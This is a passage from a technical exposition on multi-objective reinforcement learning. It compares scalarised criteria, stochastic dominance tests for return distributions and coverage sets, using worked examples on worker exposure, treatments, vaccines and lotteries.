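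Some decisions have effects on more than one timescale, so neither SER nor ESR is enough alone. In the problem of the employer whose three workers handle toxic substances, chronic harm suits SER. Acute harm comes from a single day's dose, so the utility function has to apply to each step's reward. Mertens and colleagues add a third kind of harm, which depends on the total dose over one month. A run lasts one month, so this harm suits ESR.

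They also mention harm from exposure over about 90 days, or roughly three runs. For n = 3 in the calculation above, treatment B is still better than A.

Even without randomness, a dominated policy can be best when utility depends on each day's exposure rather than the total. Suppose one schedule exposes a worker to 0 units on the first day and 40 on the second, while another exposes the worker to 21 units each day. The first schedule dominates because its total is 40 units instead of 42. But if harm begins at 25 units a day, the second schedule is safer.

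In their experiment, each worker absorbs a share of a task's toxicity that depends on skill. Before random noise, the daily doses are:

| Worker | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The employer assigns the tasks each day for 30 days. An S-shaped daily utility function drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around a dose of 25, and a similar monthly function drops around 400. Both add up the results for the three workers, so the maximum is 3. Mertens and colleagues trained one policy for each of the three timescales and a fourth for the product of the three utilities, with these results:

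- The daily policy mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skill.
- The ESR policy rotated the tasks and kept every worker's monthly dose close to 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
- The SER policy kept the first two workers below 400 at the expense of the third, who is the least experienced.
- The combined policy gave the third worker the most toxic task even more often.

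Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection, and that looking only at daily doses or only at ESR could hide this need.

Their formulas can be used to check these results by comparing two fixed schedules, with a noise standard deviation of 10. The first matches tasks to skill, assigning workers 1, 2 and 3 to tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively. It scores about 2.6 on the daily function and 1.8 on the monthly one under both SER and ESR. The second always gives worker 3 the most toxic task, worker 1 the middle one and worker 2 the safest, and scores about 1.9 on all three measures. The daily and monthly timescales therefore favour different schedules, as Mertens and colleagues argue.

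But the trained policies don't seem to be the best ones for their criteria. Keeping every worker at a monthly dose of 400 gives each a utility of about 0.5, or 1.5 in total, which is less than either fixed schedule achieves under ESR. On the combined objective, the skill-based schedule scores about 8.4, while the one that sacrifices worker 3 scores about 7.3. Mertens and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds each, so part of the difference between their policies probably comes from the algorithms. The experiment is good evidence that timescales can conflict, but not that taking them all into account requires sacrificing a worker.

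The monthly function also favors sacrificing a worker because it is almost flat at high doses, so a worker already far above 400 loses hardly any further utility from more exposure. An employer who wanted to protect everyone would need a function that keeps falling, or one that gives priority to the worst-off worker.

Mertens and colleagues expect such conflicts to be common. A company may care about the average time to complete an order because this determines its costs, but also about individual waiting times because a few customers who wait very long can damage its reputation. In radiation therapy, the total dose must be high enough to kill the tumour, but the dose in each session must be low enough to spare the surrounding organs.

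### Utility at two levels

Kim and colleagues propose an objective that applies one set of functions to each run and another function to the averages. In the notation used here, it is

h(E[f₁(G)], …, E[f_k(G)])

The inner functions f₁ to f_k measure different kinds of utility within a run, and the outer function h combines their averages. The criterion reduces to SER if the inner functions return the individual objectives, and to ESR if h is a sum.

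One family of such objectives has a parameter α between 0 and 1 that controls where balance is rewarded. The inner functions transform each objective's return x into (x^α − 1)/α, which approaches log x as α approaches 0. At α = 0, the objective rewards balance within each run, and at α = 1 it rewards balance only between the averages.

In the mining example, the coin toss between the outer sites treats both minerals equally, so we need only compare the average of 9^α and 1^α with 4^α. At α = 1/2, both equal 2, so the coin toss and the middle site tie. The middle site is better for smaller α and the coin toss for larger α.

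Kim and colleagues tested the family in a simulation where a taxi serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 runs, the ESR policy served both groups in each run. The SER policy served only one group per run and balanced service across runs by varying which group it served. As α increased from 0, runs that served a single group gradually replaced the balanced ones.

In a second simulation, an agent moved through a maze with three goal regions, each with its own objective. The SER policy's returns were higher on average than the ESR policy's but varied much more between runs. A planner who compared only the averages could easily discard the ESR policy. Intermediate values of α kept some of the SER policy's advantage in average return while limiting the variation.

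The inner and outer functions can also favour opposite behaviour. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot had two objectives, one for moving in each of two perpendicular directions. The inner functions rewarded specialising within a run, and the outer function rewarded balance between the average utilities. The resulting policy moved in a single direction in each run but used both directions across runs. It scored 13.69, compared with 13.05 for the best alternative. Because the outer function is a sum of logarithms, this difference means the product of the two average utilities was almost twice as high.

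With a two-level objective, a planner can again use Pareto dominance if the inner functions are known and h is strictly increasing. It has to compare policies by their averages E[f₁(G)], …, E[f_k(G)] instead of their value vectors. The earlier proof then applies with these averages as the objectives.

In the hospital example, suppose one inner function is the product of efficacy and comfort, which matters to the patient, and the other is efficacy alone, which matters to the hospital. Treatment A then averages (0, 0.5) and treatment B averages (0.2025, 0.45). Neither dominates the other, so both stay on the list.

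## Comparing whole return distributions

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), a policy's utility depends on its whole return distribution. A planner who doesn't know the utility function therefore needs to compare distributions rather than averages, and to discard a policy only if every decision maker under consideration would agree. With one objective, comparing cumulative distributions meets this requirement for all increasing utility functions. Researchers have extended this comparison to several objectives, but the extended tests meet the requirement only for some increasing utility functions. The usual stochastic order, an older concept from probability theory, meets it for all of them.

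### One objective

The cumulative distribution function of a random return X, F_X(z) = P(X ≤ z), gives the probability that X is at most z. X first-order stochastically dominates another random return Y if F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z, which means X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given threshold.

For example, suppose X pays 20 or 100 euros with equal chance, and Y pays 10 or 90 euros with equal chance. X dominates Y, although Y would pay more a quarter of the time if someone played the two gambles independently. A single coin toss could decide both gambles, so that X pays 100 and Y pays 90 on heads, and X pays 20 and Y pays 10 on tails. This changes neither gamble's own distribution, and X now always pays 10 euros more. Every increasing utility function therefore gives X the higher expected utility.

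Such a pairing, which probability theorists call a coupling, exists whenever X dominates Y. One can construct it by drawing a number p between 0 and 1 and having each gamble pay the p-quantile of its distribution. Because X dominates Y, its quantiles are never lower than Y's.

A weaker test could discard a policy that someone prefers. If Y is more likely than X to exceed some threshold z, a person who cares only about exceeding z prefers Y. This person's utility function is flat on both sides of z, but adding a small enough multiple of the return makes it strictly increasing without reversing the preference. Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, trace the equivalence between the threshold test and agreement among all expected-utility maximisers to Lehmann (1955) and Quirk and Saposnik (1962).

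For differentiable utility functions, integration by parts gives the size of the advantage:

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(z) (F_Y(z) − F_X(z)) dz

A dominating return also has at least as high an average, as setting u(z) = z shows, but a higher average does not guarantee dominance. The earlier gamble between 0 and 100 euros has a higher average than a guaranteed 40 euros, yet neither dominates the other, because people with increasing utility functions can disagree about which is better.

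### Two tests that are not interchangeable

Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, extended the idea to several objectives. They had in mind decisions that someone carries out only once, such as a town with solar farms choosing between a gas plant and battery storage. Their first definition of ESR dominance requires X to be at least as likely as Y to exceed any level of utility, for every increasing utility function. Nobody can check every utility function one by one, so they offer two substitutes:

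- **Upper-tail test:** for every vector of thresholds v, X is at least as likely as Y to produce a return that Pareto-dominates v.
- **Joint cumulative test:** for every v, F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v), where F_X(v) is the probability that X is no higher than v on any objective.

Both tests also require a strict inequality for at least one v. Hayes and colleagues write that a planner can use either test, but the two can disagree when there are two objectives. A return that is not at or below both thresholds is above at least one of them, so the joint cumulative test compares the chances of exceeding at least one threshold, while the upper-tail test compares the chances of exceeding both.

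The hospital treatments A and C show how the joint cumulative and upper-tail tests can disagree. A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and C gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), also with equal chance. With a threshold of 0.5 for each objective, A always exceeds exactly one threshold, while C exceeds both or neither. A passes the joint cumulative test against C but fails the upper-tail test.

One experiment by Hayes and colleagues used five imaginary vaccines with random ratings for safety and effectiveness. The joint cumulative test eliminates all but vaccines 1 and 3. Their average ratings are (3.7, 1.85) and (3.8, 3.5), so comparing averages would keep only vaccine 3. But vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's safety rating is never below 2, so a cautious patient might well choose vaccine 1.

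The learning algorithm had to estimate the distributions from simulated trials. It needed about 120,000 trials to find the right set and estimate both cumulative distributions to within 0.01 everywhere.

### Distributional dominance and the Pareto front

Röpke and colleagues found a problem with the strict inequality in the joint cumulative test. Suppose X gives (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3, while Y gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3. X passes the test against Y, with a strict inequality at (2, 2), where F_X is 0 and F_Y is 1/3. But X and Y have the same distribution on each objective, so someone whose utility is the sum of the two objectives gets 6 on average from either. The two policies also have the same value vector, so the test can discard a policy on the Pareto front.

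Their own criterion, distributional dominance, avoids this by changing the second condition. X distributionally dominates Y if

1. F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and
2. on at least one objective, X's own distribution is strictly better, in the first-order sense, than Y's.

The distributional undominated set (DUS) consists of the policies that no other policy distributionally dominates. It contains the Pareto front, because distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance.

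1. If we raise the threshold on every objective except i until it no longer matters, the joint cumulative distributions turn into the distributions of objective i alone. X's cumulative distribution is therefore nowhere above Y's on any single objective.
2. By the formula for one objective, with u(z) = z, X's average is at least as high as Y's on every objective.
3. On the objective where X's distribution is strictly better, the cumulative distributions differ at some threshold. Cumulative distributions are continuous from the right, so they also differ on a short interval above it. The integral is then positive, and X's average is strictly higher.

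So X Pareto-dominates Y, and no policy can distributionally dominate one on the Pareto front.

The DUS can also contain policies that are not on the front. Treatment A Pareto-dominates treatment B, which always gives (0.45, 0.45). But A has a 1/2 chance of an efficacy no higher than 0.2, and B has no such chance, so A does not distributionally dominate B.

A program that runs the joint cumulative test needs to check thresholds at every combination of the values that occur on each objective, not just at the return vectors. For example, suppose X gives (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chance, and Y gives (0, 0) or (2, 2) with equal chance. F_X is never above F_Y at these four vectors, but at (1, 1), F_X is 1 and F_Y is 1/2. A program that skipped (1, 1) would discard Y, whose average is twice as high on both objectives.

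### Who the guarantee covers

Röpke and colleagues prove that if X distributionally dominates Y, then X has strictly higher expected utility, provided that

- there are two objectives,
- the utility function is strictly increasing, and
- its cross-derivative u₁₂ is nowhere positive.

The last condition describes what Richard called multivariate risk aversion in 1975. A person with this attitude likes a lottery between (high, low) and (low, high) at least as much as one between (high, high) and (low, low), because the second lottery can give the worst outcome.

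We can see why the condition is needed by extending the formula for one objective. Let D(t, z) = F_Y(t, z) − F_X(t, z), let D₁ and D₂ be the same differences for each objective alone, and let b₁ and b₂ be upper bounds on the returns. Then

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u₁(t, b₂) D₁(t) dt + ∫ u₂(b₁, z) D₂(z) dz − ∬ u₁₂(t, z) D(t, z) dt dz

If X distributionally dominates Y, all three differences are non-negative. The sum of the first two terms is then positive, because u is strictly increasing and X is strictly better on at least one objective. The last term cannot reduce X's advantage if u₁₂ is never positive, but if u₁₂ is positive, it counts against X and can outweigh the other two.

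The product utility in the hospital example has u₁₂ = 1, so the guarantee does not cover the patient Röpke and colleagues use to motivate their criterion. The DUS keeps treatment B in that example, but in other cases it can omit the policy such a patient would choose.

#### A counterexample

Röpke and colleagues themselves use the X and Y above to show that joint cumulative dominance isn't enough for every strictly increasing utility function. That pair is not a case of distributional dominance, because the two policies have the same distribution on each objective. But adding 0.1 to both of X's returns makes it one:

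- X gives (2.1, 4.1) with probability 2/3 and (4.1, 2.1) with probability 1/3.
- Y gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3.

The addition can only lower F_X, so the first condition still holds, and X is now strictly better on each objective alone. X therefore distributionally dominates Y. But the product of X's returns is always 8.61, while Y's average product is (4 + 8 + 16)/3 ≈ 9.33. In the formula, X gains 0.82 from the first two terms and loses 1.54 from the last. Y has the higher average product for any addition below about 0.21.

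Other utility functions give different results:

| Utility function | Sign of u₁₂ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁v₂ | positive | 8.61 | 9.33 |
| log v₁ + log v₂ | zero | 2.15 | 2.08 |
| √(v₁ + v₂) | negative | 2.49 | 2.43 |

The first two functions rank all certain outcomes in the same order, so a planner can't use such rankings to determine whether the guarantee applies. The guarantee covers neither decision maker in the case study by Röpke and colleagues. Both the one with the product utility and the one who cares about the smaller return prefer Y, which gives the latter an expected utility of 2.67 compared with 2.1.

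Later descriptions of the result often omit the condition. Rodriguez-Soto defines stochastic dominance by the joint cumulative test and cites Röpke and colleagues for the claim that any user with a strictly increasing utility function prefers a policy whose return distribution stochastically dominates another's. For strictly increasing functions in general, Röpke and colleagues prove only the converse: if every user with such a function strictly prefers X to Y, then X distributionally dominates Y. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022), in a short summary of their paper, also present the joint cumulative test as valid for all increasing utility functions, but the full paper's proof for two objectives assumes that u₁₂ is not positive.

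#### Why the test penalises correlation

According to *Decomposing Bivariate Dominance for Social Welfare Comparisons* (Marling, Range and colleagues, 2018), with two objectives, X passes the joint cumulative test against Y exactly when X's distribution can be turned into Y's using two kinds of step. One kind moves probability to a worse outcome. The other, a correlation-increasing switch, takes equal probability from two outcomes such as (2, 4) and (4, 2) and moves it to (2, 2) and (4, 4). This explains the counterexample, where lowering X's returns by 0.1 and then making one switch, of probability 1/3, gives Y.

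Everyone with an increasing utility function dislikes or is indifferent to the first kind of step, but people disagree about the second. Marling and colleagues study populations, where a switch leaves some people well off in every respect and others badly off in every respect. A test meant to penalize inequality reasonably counts this as a loss. But for a patient who needs a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, the same switch is an improvement.

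Such a patient can use a different test, which sets a threshold for each objective and compares the policies' chances of exceeding both. If X is at least as likely as Y to exceed both thresholds, whatever the thresholds are, then X has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function whose cross-derivative is nowhere negative. In the counterexample, neither policy passes this test, because only Y can exceed 3 on both objectives and only X can exceed 2.05 on the first and 4.05 on the second. The planner would therefore keep both policies.

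There are two further points about the scope of the guarantee:

- **Independent objectives:** the sign of u₁₂ doesn't matter if the two objectives are independent under each policy. Joint cumulative dominance implies dominance on each objective separately, so we can couple each objective's returns separately. X's return is then never lower on either. Röpke and colleagues remark that the earlier work on ESR dominance implicitly assumes independence.
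- **More objectives:** the joint cumulative test needs further conditions when there are more than two objectives. With three, for instance, the third-order cross-derivative must not be negative. Scarsini (1988), in *Dominance Conditions for Multivariate Utility Functions*, gives dominance conditions for any number of objectives, assuming risk aversion across every number of them. It is hard to imagine asking a decision maker about the sign of a third-order cross-derivative.

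### The usual stochastic order

A planner who knows only that utility is increasing needs a test that does not depend on cross-derivatives. An upper set is a set of return vectors which, if it contains v, also contains every vector at least as high as v on all objectives. We can think of it as a standard for what counts as good enough. X is at least as good as Y in the usual stochastic order if it is at least as likely to meet every such standard:

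P(X ∈ U) ≥ P(Y ∈ U) for every upper set U

Tarp and Østerdal apply the same idea to poverty. One population dominates another if its share of poor people is no larger, wherever one draws the poverty line across several dimensions of welfare.

The following three statements are equivalent:

1. X is at least as likely as Y to fall in every upper set.
2. E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every weakly increasing utility function u.
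3. There is a coupling of X and Y in which X's return is always at least as high as Y's on every objective.

The third statement implies the second because u(X) is then at least u(Y) in every pair of runs. The second implies the first because a function that is 1 inside an upper set and 0 outside is weakly increasing. Proving that the first implies the third is harder. *First-order Dominance* (Range and Østerdal, 2019) derives this step from Strassen's 1965 theorem. *The mass transfer approach to multivariate discrete first order stochastic dominance* (Østerdal, 2010) gives a more elementary proof for finite distributions. It starts with arbitrary transfers of probability between outcomes and gradually rearranges them until each one goes to a worse outcome.

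If X is at least as good as Y in this order and their distributions differ, everyone with a strictly increasing utility function strictly prefers X, so it is safe to discard Y. No safe pairwise test can discard more. If X is not at least as good as Y in this order, then Y is more likely than X to fall in some upper set, and someone whose utility function rewards little besides landing in that set prefers Y.

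This test requires more than distributional dominance, so it discards fewer policies. It keeps every policy in the DUS and every policy on the Pareto front.

A policy can pass both the upper-tail test and the joint cumulative test against another policy and still be worse for some users. Suppose M gives (2.1, 3.1), (1.1, 2.1) or (2.1, 1.1) with equal probability, and N gives (1, 3), (2, 2) or (1, 1) with equal probability. M passes both tests and distributionally dominates N. But someone who needs the two components to total at least 4 succeeds with probability 1/3 under M and 2/3 under N. The set of vectors with a total of at least 4 is an upper set, but its boundary slopes, so neither test checks it.

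Inconsistent terminology probably contributed to the confusion. Range and Østerdal point out that some economists use "first-order dominance" for the usual stochastic order, while others use it for the joint cumulative test. Probability theorists call the joint cumulative test the lower orthant order. *Stochastic Orders* by Shaked and Shanthikumar is a standard reference for both orders.

### Checking the order as a flow problem

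There are too many upper sets to check one by one. On a grid with n₁ values for the first objective and n₂ for the second, their number, including the empty set and the whole grid, is the binomial coefficient

(n₁ + n₂)! / (n₁! n₂!)

This is 20 for a 3 × 3 grid, 184,756 for a 10 × 10 grid and about 138 billion for a 20 × 20 grid.

Looking for a coupling is much faster. Range and Østerdal (2013), in *Checking Bivariate First Order Dominance*, treat this as a transport problem. Each outcome xᵢ of X is a supplier with probability pᵢ to deliver, and each outcome yⱼ of Y is a customer who needs probability qⱼ. A supplier can deliver only to customers whose outcome is no higher than its own on any objective. If zᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ, the conditions are

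Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = pᵢ for every i

Σᵢ zᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every j

zᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and zᵢⱼ = 0 unless xᵢ is at least as high as yⱼ on every objective

X is at least as good as Y in the usual stochastic order exactly when these conditions have a solution. The solution is a coupling in which zᵢⱼ is the probability of pairing xᵢ with yⱼ. A linear programme or a maximum-flow algorithm can find it for any number of objectives.

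For two objectives, Range and Østerdal give a simple procedure. It goes through the suppliers in ascending order of their first objective, breaking ties in favor of the higher second objective. Each supplier delivers to the customers within reach, starting with those highest on the second objective. This order works because later suppliers are at least as high on the first objective, so only the second can prevent them from reaching the remaining customers. A refined version that does not construct the transfers runs in time proportional to the number of cells in the grid.

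Comparing vaccine 1 with vaccine 4 from the earlier experiment gives these deliveries:

| Outcome of vaccine 1 | Outcome of vaccine 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.05 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.05 |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 0.10 |
| (4, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.35 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.40 |
| (4, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.05 |

The deliveries use up all the probability of vaccine 1 and meet the full demand of vaccine 4. In every row, the outcome on the left is at least as good on both objectives, so no patient with an increasing utility function has a reason to choose vaccine 4. Vaccine 1 beats vaccines 2 and 5 in the same way. The usual stochastic order therefore leaves vaccines 1 and 3, as does the joint cumulative test. The two tests also agree in the other experiment by Hayes and colleagues, so neither experiment could have revealed the problem with the weaker test.

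For the counterexample, the possible deliveries are:

- from (2.1, 4.1), which has a supply of 2/3, to (2, 2) and (2, 4)
- from (4.1, 2.1), which has a supply of 1/3, to (2, 2) only

Neither outcome of X is at least 4 on both objectives, so neither can be matched to Y's outcome (4, 4). At most 2/3 of the probability can be matched, so X fails the test. Y also fails against X, because its outcome (2, 2) is lower than each of X's outcomes on at least one objective and can't be matched to either. The planner therefore has to keep both policies.

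A failed flow also shows what kind of decision maker would object to discarding Y. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, if the suppliers can't meet the demand, there is a group of customers whose total demand exceeds the supply of everyone who can reach them. The vectors at least as high as some customer in this group form an upper set that Y is more likely to reach than X. Here the group consists only of (4, 4), so someone who needs at least 4 on both objectives would object. A planner could ask the actual decision maker whether such a requirement is plausible before keeping Y for that reason alone.

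Both the usual stochastic order and distributional dominance are very sensitive to rare bad outcomes. Suppose X gives (100, 100) with probability 0.99 and (0, 0) otherwise, while Y always gives (1, 1). X does not dominate Y under either test, because an increasing utility function may assign extremely low utility to returns below 1. When a planner estimates the distributions from simulated runs, a single very bad run can therefore prevent a policy from dominating any other.

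## Undominated policies that nobody would choose

The dominance tests so far compare two policies at a time. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), a policy can pass all of these tests and still not be the best policy for any utility function, because every user prefers some other policy, but not all prefer the same one. To find such policies, a planner has to compare each policy with mixtures of the others.

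### Surviving every pairwise comparison

*Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives an example with three lotteries that pay 0, 1 or 2 dollars. The utility of 0 dollars is 0, the utility of 2 dollars is 1, and the utility of 1 dollar is a, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
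| L2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a |
| L3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 + a/3 |

L3 is better than L1 if a is above 5/6, and better than L2 if a is below 1/3, so neither L1 nor L2 dominates it. But nobody would choose L3 from the three, because no value of a satisfies both conditions.

A mixture that plays L1 with probability 2/3 and L2 with probability 1/3 pays each of the three amounts with probability 1/3, so its expected utility is (1 + a)/3. This is 1/9 more than L3's for every value of a.

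The mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of L1 and L2, so at least one of them is as good as the mixture. A planner can therefore drop L3 and let the user choose between L1 and L2.

### Why such a mixture exists

Suppose that Y is the random return of the policy in question, and X₁, …, Xₙ are the returns of the other policies. For mixture weights λ and a utility function u, the mixture's advantage over Y is

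A(λ, u) = λ₁E[u(X₁)] + … + λₙE[u(Xₙ)] − E[u(Y)]

This is linear in λ. It is also linear in u, so averaging two utility functions averages the advantages.

We need the class of utility functions to be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, and compact, which here means closed and bounded. If there are finitely many possible return vectors, we can place them on a grid. One suitable class then consists of the functions that are 0 at the worst grid point and 1 at the best, and that increase by at least some small amount ε with every step up the grid. Without a fixed scale, we could make any advantage as small as we like by multiplying the utility function by a tiny number.

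Under these assumptions, the minimax theorem gives

min over u of max over λ of A(λ, u) = max over λ of min over u of A(λ, u)

Each side has a direct interpretation:

- **Left side:** for a given u, the best mixture puts all its weight on the best single policy. The left side is therefore the smallest amount by which Y falls short of the best alternative. It is positive exactly when Y is best for no u in the class.
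- **Right side:** this is the largest advantage that one mixture can guarantee for every u. It is positive exactly when some mixture beats Y for all of them.

Since the two sides are equal, a policy is best for no utility function in the class exactly when some mixture beats it for every such function. In the lottery example, both sides are 1/9. L3 comes closest to being best at a = 1/2, where L1 and L2 both beat it by 1/9, and the mixture above beats it by at least 1/9 for every a. An even mixture of L1 and L2 also beats L3 for every a, but its margin falls towards 1/36 as a approaches 0.

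The argument does not apply to scalarised expected returns (SER) with a nonlinear utility function, because the utility of an average vector is not the average of the utilities. A planner doesn't need the argument in that case, because if there are finitely many value vectors, every Pareto-optimal vector is the best of them for some strictly increasing utility function.

#### Earlier versions of the result

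The result for single-objective returns goes back to Fishburn (1974), in *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions*. Bawa and colleagues (1985) turned the single-objective test into a linear programme in *On determination of stochastic dominance optimal sets*.

A similar result in game theory is Pearce's lemma, from 1984. In a finite game, a strategy is not a best response to any belief about the opponents if and only if some mixed strategy has a higher expected payoff whatever they do. Suppose that one strategy gives a player 0 if the opponent goes left and 1 if the opponent goes right, and a second gives the reverse. A third strategy that always gives 0.4 is never a best response, because choosing between the first two by coin toss gives 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does. If the third strategy gave 0.7, it would be the best response to a belief that left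 and right are equally likely. Beliefs here correspond to utility functions in the policy problem.

Cheng and Börgers cover both cases with one theorem. They prove it using hyperplanes that separate convex sets, whereas Pearce's proof used equilibria of zero-sum games. In decision analysis, Hazen wrote about the same property in 1986, calling it "potential optimality", for a person whose utility function the analyst knows only in part.

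Investors face the problem on a larger scale because they can combine assets in many ways. *Wanted*, an article on testing portfolios, argues that pairwise algorithms are of limited use when there are more than two alternatives, and Post (2017), in *Empirical tests for stochastic dominance optimality*, recommends a joint test instead. A diversified portfolio averages the returns of its assets within each run, so it differs from a mixture in the sense used here, which picks one asset for each run.

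### Ties

The theorem still holds for weakly increasing utility functions, but it doesn't help a planner discard any policies. This class includes constant functions, under which a user is indifferent between all policies, so every policy is possibly optimal and no mixture can be strictly better under every function in the class.

Restricting the class to strictly increasing functions solves this problem. Strictly increasing functions can get arbitrarily close to flat ones, so the class is not closed and the minimax argument does not apply directly. But Cheng and Börgers prove that convexity alone is enough for a slightly weaker conclusion. If Y is best for no function in the class, some mixture is at least as good as Y for every function in the class and better for at least one.

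This mixture is better than Y for every strictly increasing function, because it is at least as good in the usual stochastic order and has a different distribution. So if there are finitely many policies and return vectors, a policy is possibly optimal for this class of functions unless a mixture beats it in the usual stochastic order.

Some possibly optimal policies are still unnecessary. Suppose a lottery L4 pays 0, 1 or 2 dollars with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same distribution as an even mixture of L1 and L2. At a = 1/2, all three have the same expected utility, so L4 is optimal. At any other value of a, either L1 or L2 is better than L4, so a user who can choose between L1 and L2 never needs L4.

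Cheng and Börgers prove that the policies that are the only best choice for some utility function form the smallest coverage set, provided that the class of utility functions is convex and no two policies are equivalent for every user. A planner can find this set by removing, in any order, policies that some mixture of the remaining ones matches or beats for every user. The planner must remove them one at a time because, if two policies were identical, each would match the other, and removing both at once could lose the best option.

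#### When the class is not convex

Suppose a committee has two members, the first with a = 0.2 and the second with a = 0.9. Lottery L5 pays 0, 1 or 2 dollars with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first member prefers L1 to L5 (0.5 against 0.4), and the second prefers L2 to L5 (0.9 against 0.75). Yet no mixture of L1 and L2 beats L5 for both members, because the first prefers the mixture only if the weight on L1 is above 2/3, and the second only if it is below 3/8.

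The theorem fails here because a class of two utility functions is not convex. Adding their averages to the class shows why L5 is undominated. At a = 0.55, L5 scores 0.575, more than L1's 0.5 and L2's 0.55. The planner can drop L5 if the members each choose for themselves, but L5 is the best choice if they have to agree on one lottery and want to maximise their average utility.

*An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) proves a related result for groups whose members' preferences are uncertain. Under conditions that include convexity, if no single alternative improves on a lottery for the group under every possible combination of the members' utility functions, then that lottery is Pareto-efficient under at least one of those combinations.

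### The convex distributional undominated set

Röpke and colleagues apply the same idea to several objectives. Their convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) contains the policies that no mixture distributionally dominates. A single policy is a mixture with all its weight on that policy, so the CDUS is a subset of the distributional undominated set (DUS).

Their guarantee covers two objectives and strictly increasing utility functions whose cross-derivative is never positive. If a mixture of X₁, …, Xₙ distributionally dominates Y, every user with such a function gets

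λ₁E[u(X₁)] + … + λₙE[u(Xₙ)] > E[u(Y)]

An average can exceed E[u(Y)] only if at least one of its terms does, so each user prefers some Xᵢ to Y, though different users may prefer different Xᵢ.

If there are finitely many policies and return vectors, the converse also holds. If Y is best for none of these users, then by linear programming duality some mixture has a strictly higher expected utility for all of them. The class includes functions arbitrarily close to one that is 0 at or below a vector of thresholds and 1 elsewhere, so the mixture's joint cumulative distribution is nowhere above Y's. The class also includes sums of separate functions of each objective, and the mixture can have a strictly higher expected utility for these only if its distribution on at least one objective is strictly better than Y's. Together, these two conditions mean that the mixture distributionally dominates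 Y. The CDUS therefore contains exactly the policies that are possibly optimal for this class.

#### The linear programme

To test a policy with return Z, Röpke and colleagues extend the linear programme by Bawa and colleagues. It has three kinds of variable:

- a weight λᵢ for each of the other policies
- a slack s(v) for each vector of thresholds v, which measures how far the mixture's joint cumulative distribution is below Z's
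- a slack l_k(t) for each objective k and threshold t, which measures the same gap for that objective alone

The constraints are

Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ(v) + s(v) = F_Z(v) for every v

Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ,ₖ(t) + l_k(t) = F_Z,ₖ(t) for every k and t

Σᵢ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0 and s(v) ≥ 0

The programme maximises the sum of the single-objective slacks l_k(t). If the maximum is positive, some mixture distributionally dominates Z. If the maximum is zero, or if no weights satisfy the constraints, Z stays in the CDUS.

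The published formula for this sum uses the policy index where it should use the threshold index. As in the pairwise test, a program also has to check every combination of the values that occur on each objective, not just the return vectors.

#### An instance solved by hand

In an example from Röpke and colleagues, policy P always returns (1, 5), policy Q always returns (5, 1), and policy R returns (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal chance. Let λ be the weight on P and 1 − λ the weight on Q. The values 1, 3 and 5 occur on each objective, so there are nine vectors of thresholds. The joint slacks for testing R are:

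| Threshold on objective 1 | Objective 2 at most 1 | Objective 2 at most 3 | Objective 2 at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 − λ |
| At most 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| At most 5 | λ − 1/2 | λ | 0 |

For example, at thresholds (1, 5), the mixture's cumulative probability is λ because only P's return in the mixture is within both thresholds. R's cumulative probability is 1/2, so the slack is 1/2 − λ.

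The top right entry requires λ ≤ 1/2 and the bottom left requires λ ≥ 1/2, so the only possible weight is 1/2. The single-objective slacks are then 1/2 at a threshold of 3 on each objective and 0 elsewhere. If we count each threshold once, they sum to 1, so the even mixture of P and Q dominates R.

#### A test for all increasing utility functions

Users whose cross-derivative can be positive, such as the patient whose utility is the product of efficacy and comfort, need a stricter test before a planner discards anything. The transport problem for the usual stochastic order can provide one if the mixture weights become variables too. The supply of each return vector x is then

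Σᵢ λᵢP(Xᵢ = x)

and it can go only to outcomes of Z that are no higher than x on any objective. The planner maximises the total probability that moves to a strictly worse outcome. If the supplies can meet all the demand and this total is positive, Z is best for no strictly increasing utility function.

R also fails this test. With P and Q each weighted 1/2, all of P's supply at (1, 5) can go to (1, 3), and all of Q's supply at (5, 1) can go to (3, 1). So no ESR user with a strictly increasing utility function would choose R when P and Q are available.

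### How the four sets nest

Röpke and colleagues define the convex hull as the set of policies that no mixture of policies Pareto-dominates. With finitely many policies, these are the policies that are best for some strictly positive weights on the objectives. The hull is part of the Pareto front, which excludes only policies that a single other policy dominates.

The hull is also part of the CDUS. If a mixture distributionally dominates a policy, it also has a value vector that Pareto-dominates the policy's, so the policy is not in the hull. Both the Pareto front and the CDUS are in turn subsets of the DUS:

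convex hull ⊆ Pareto front ⊆ DUS

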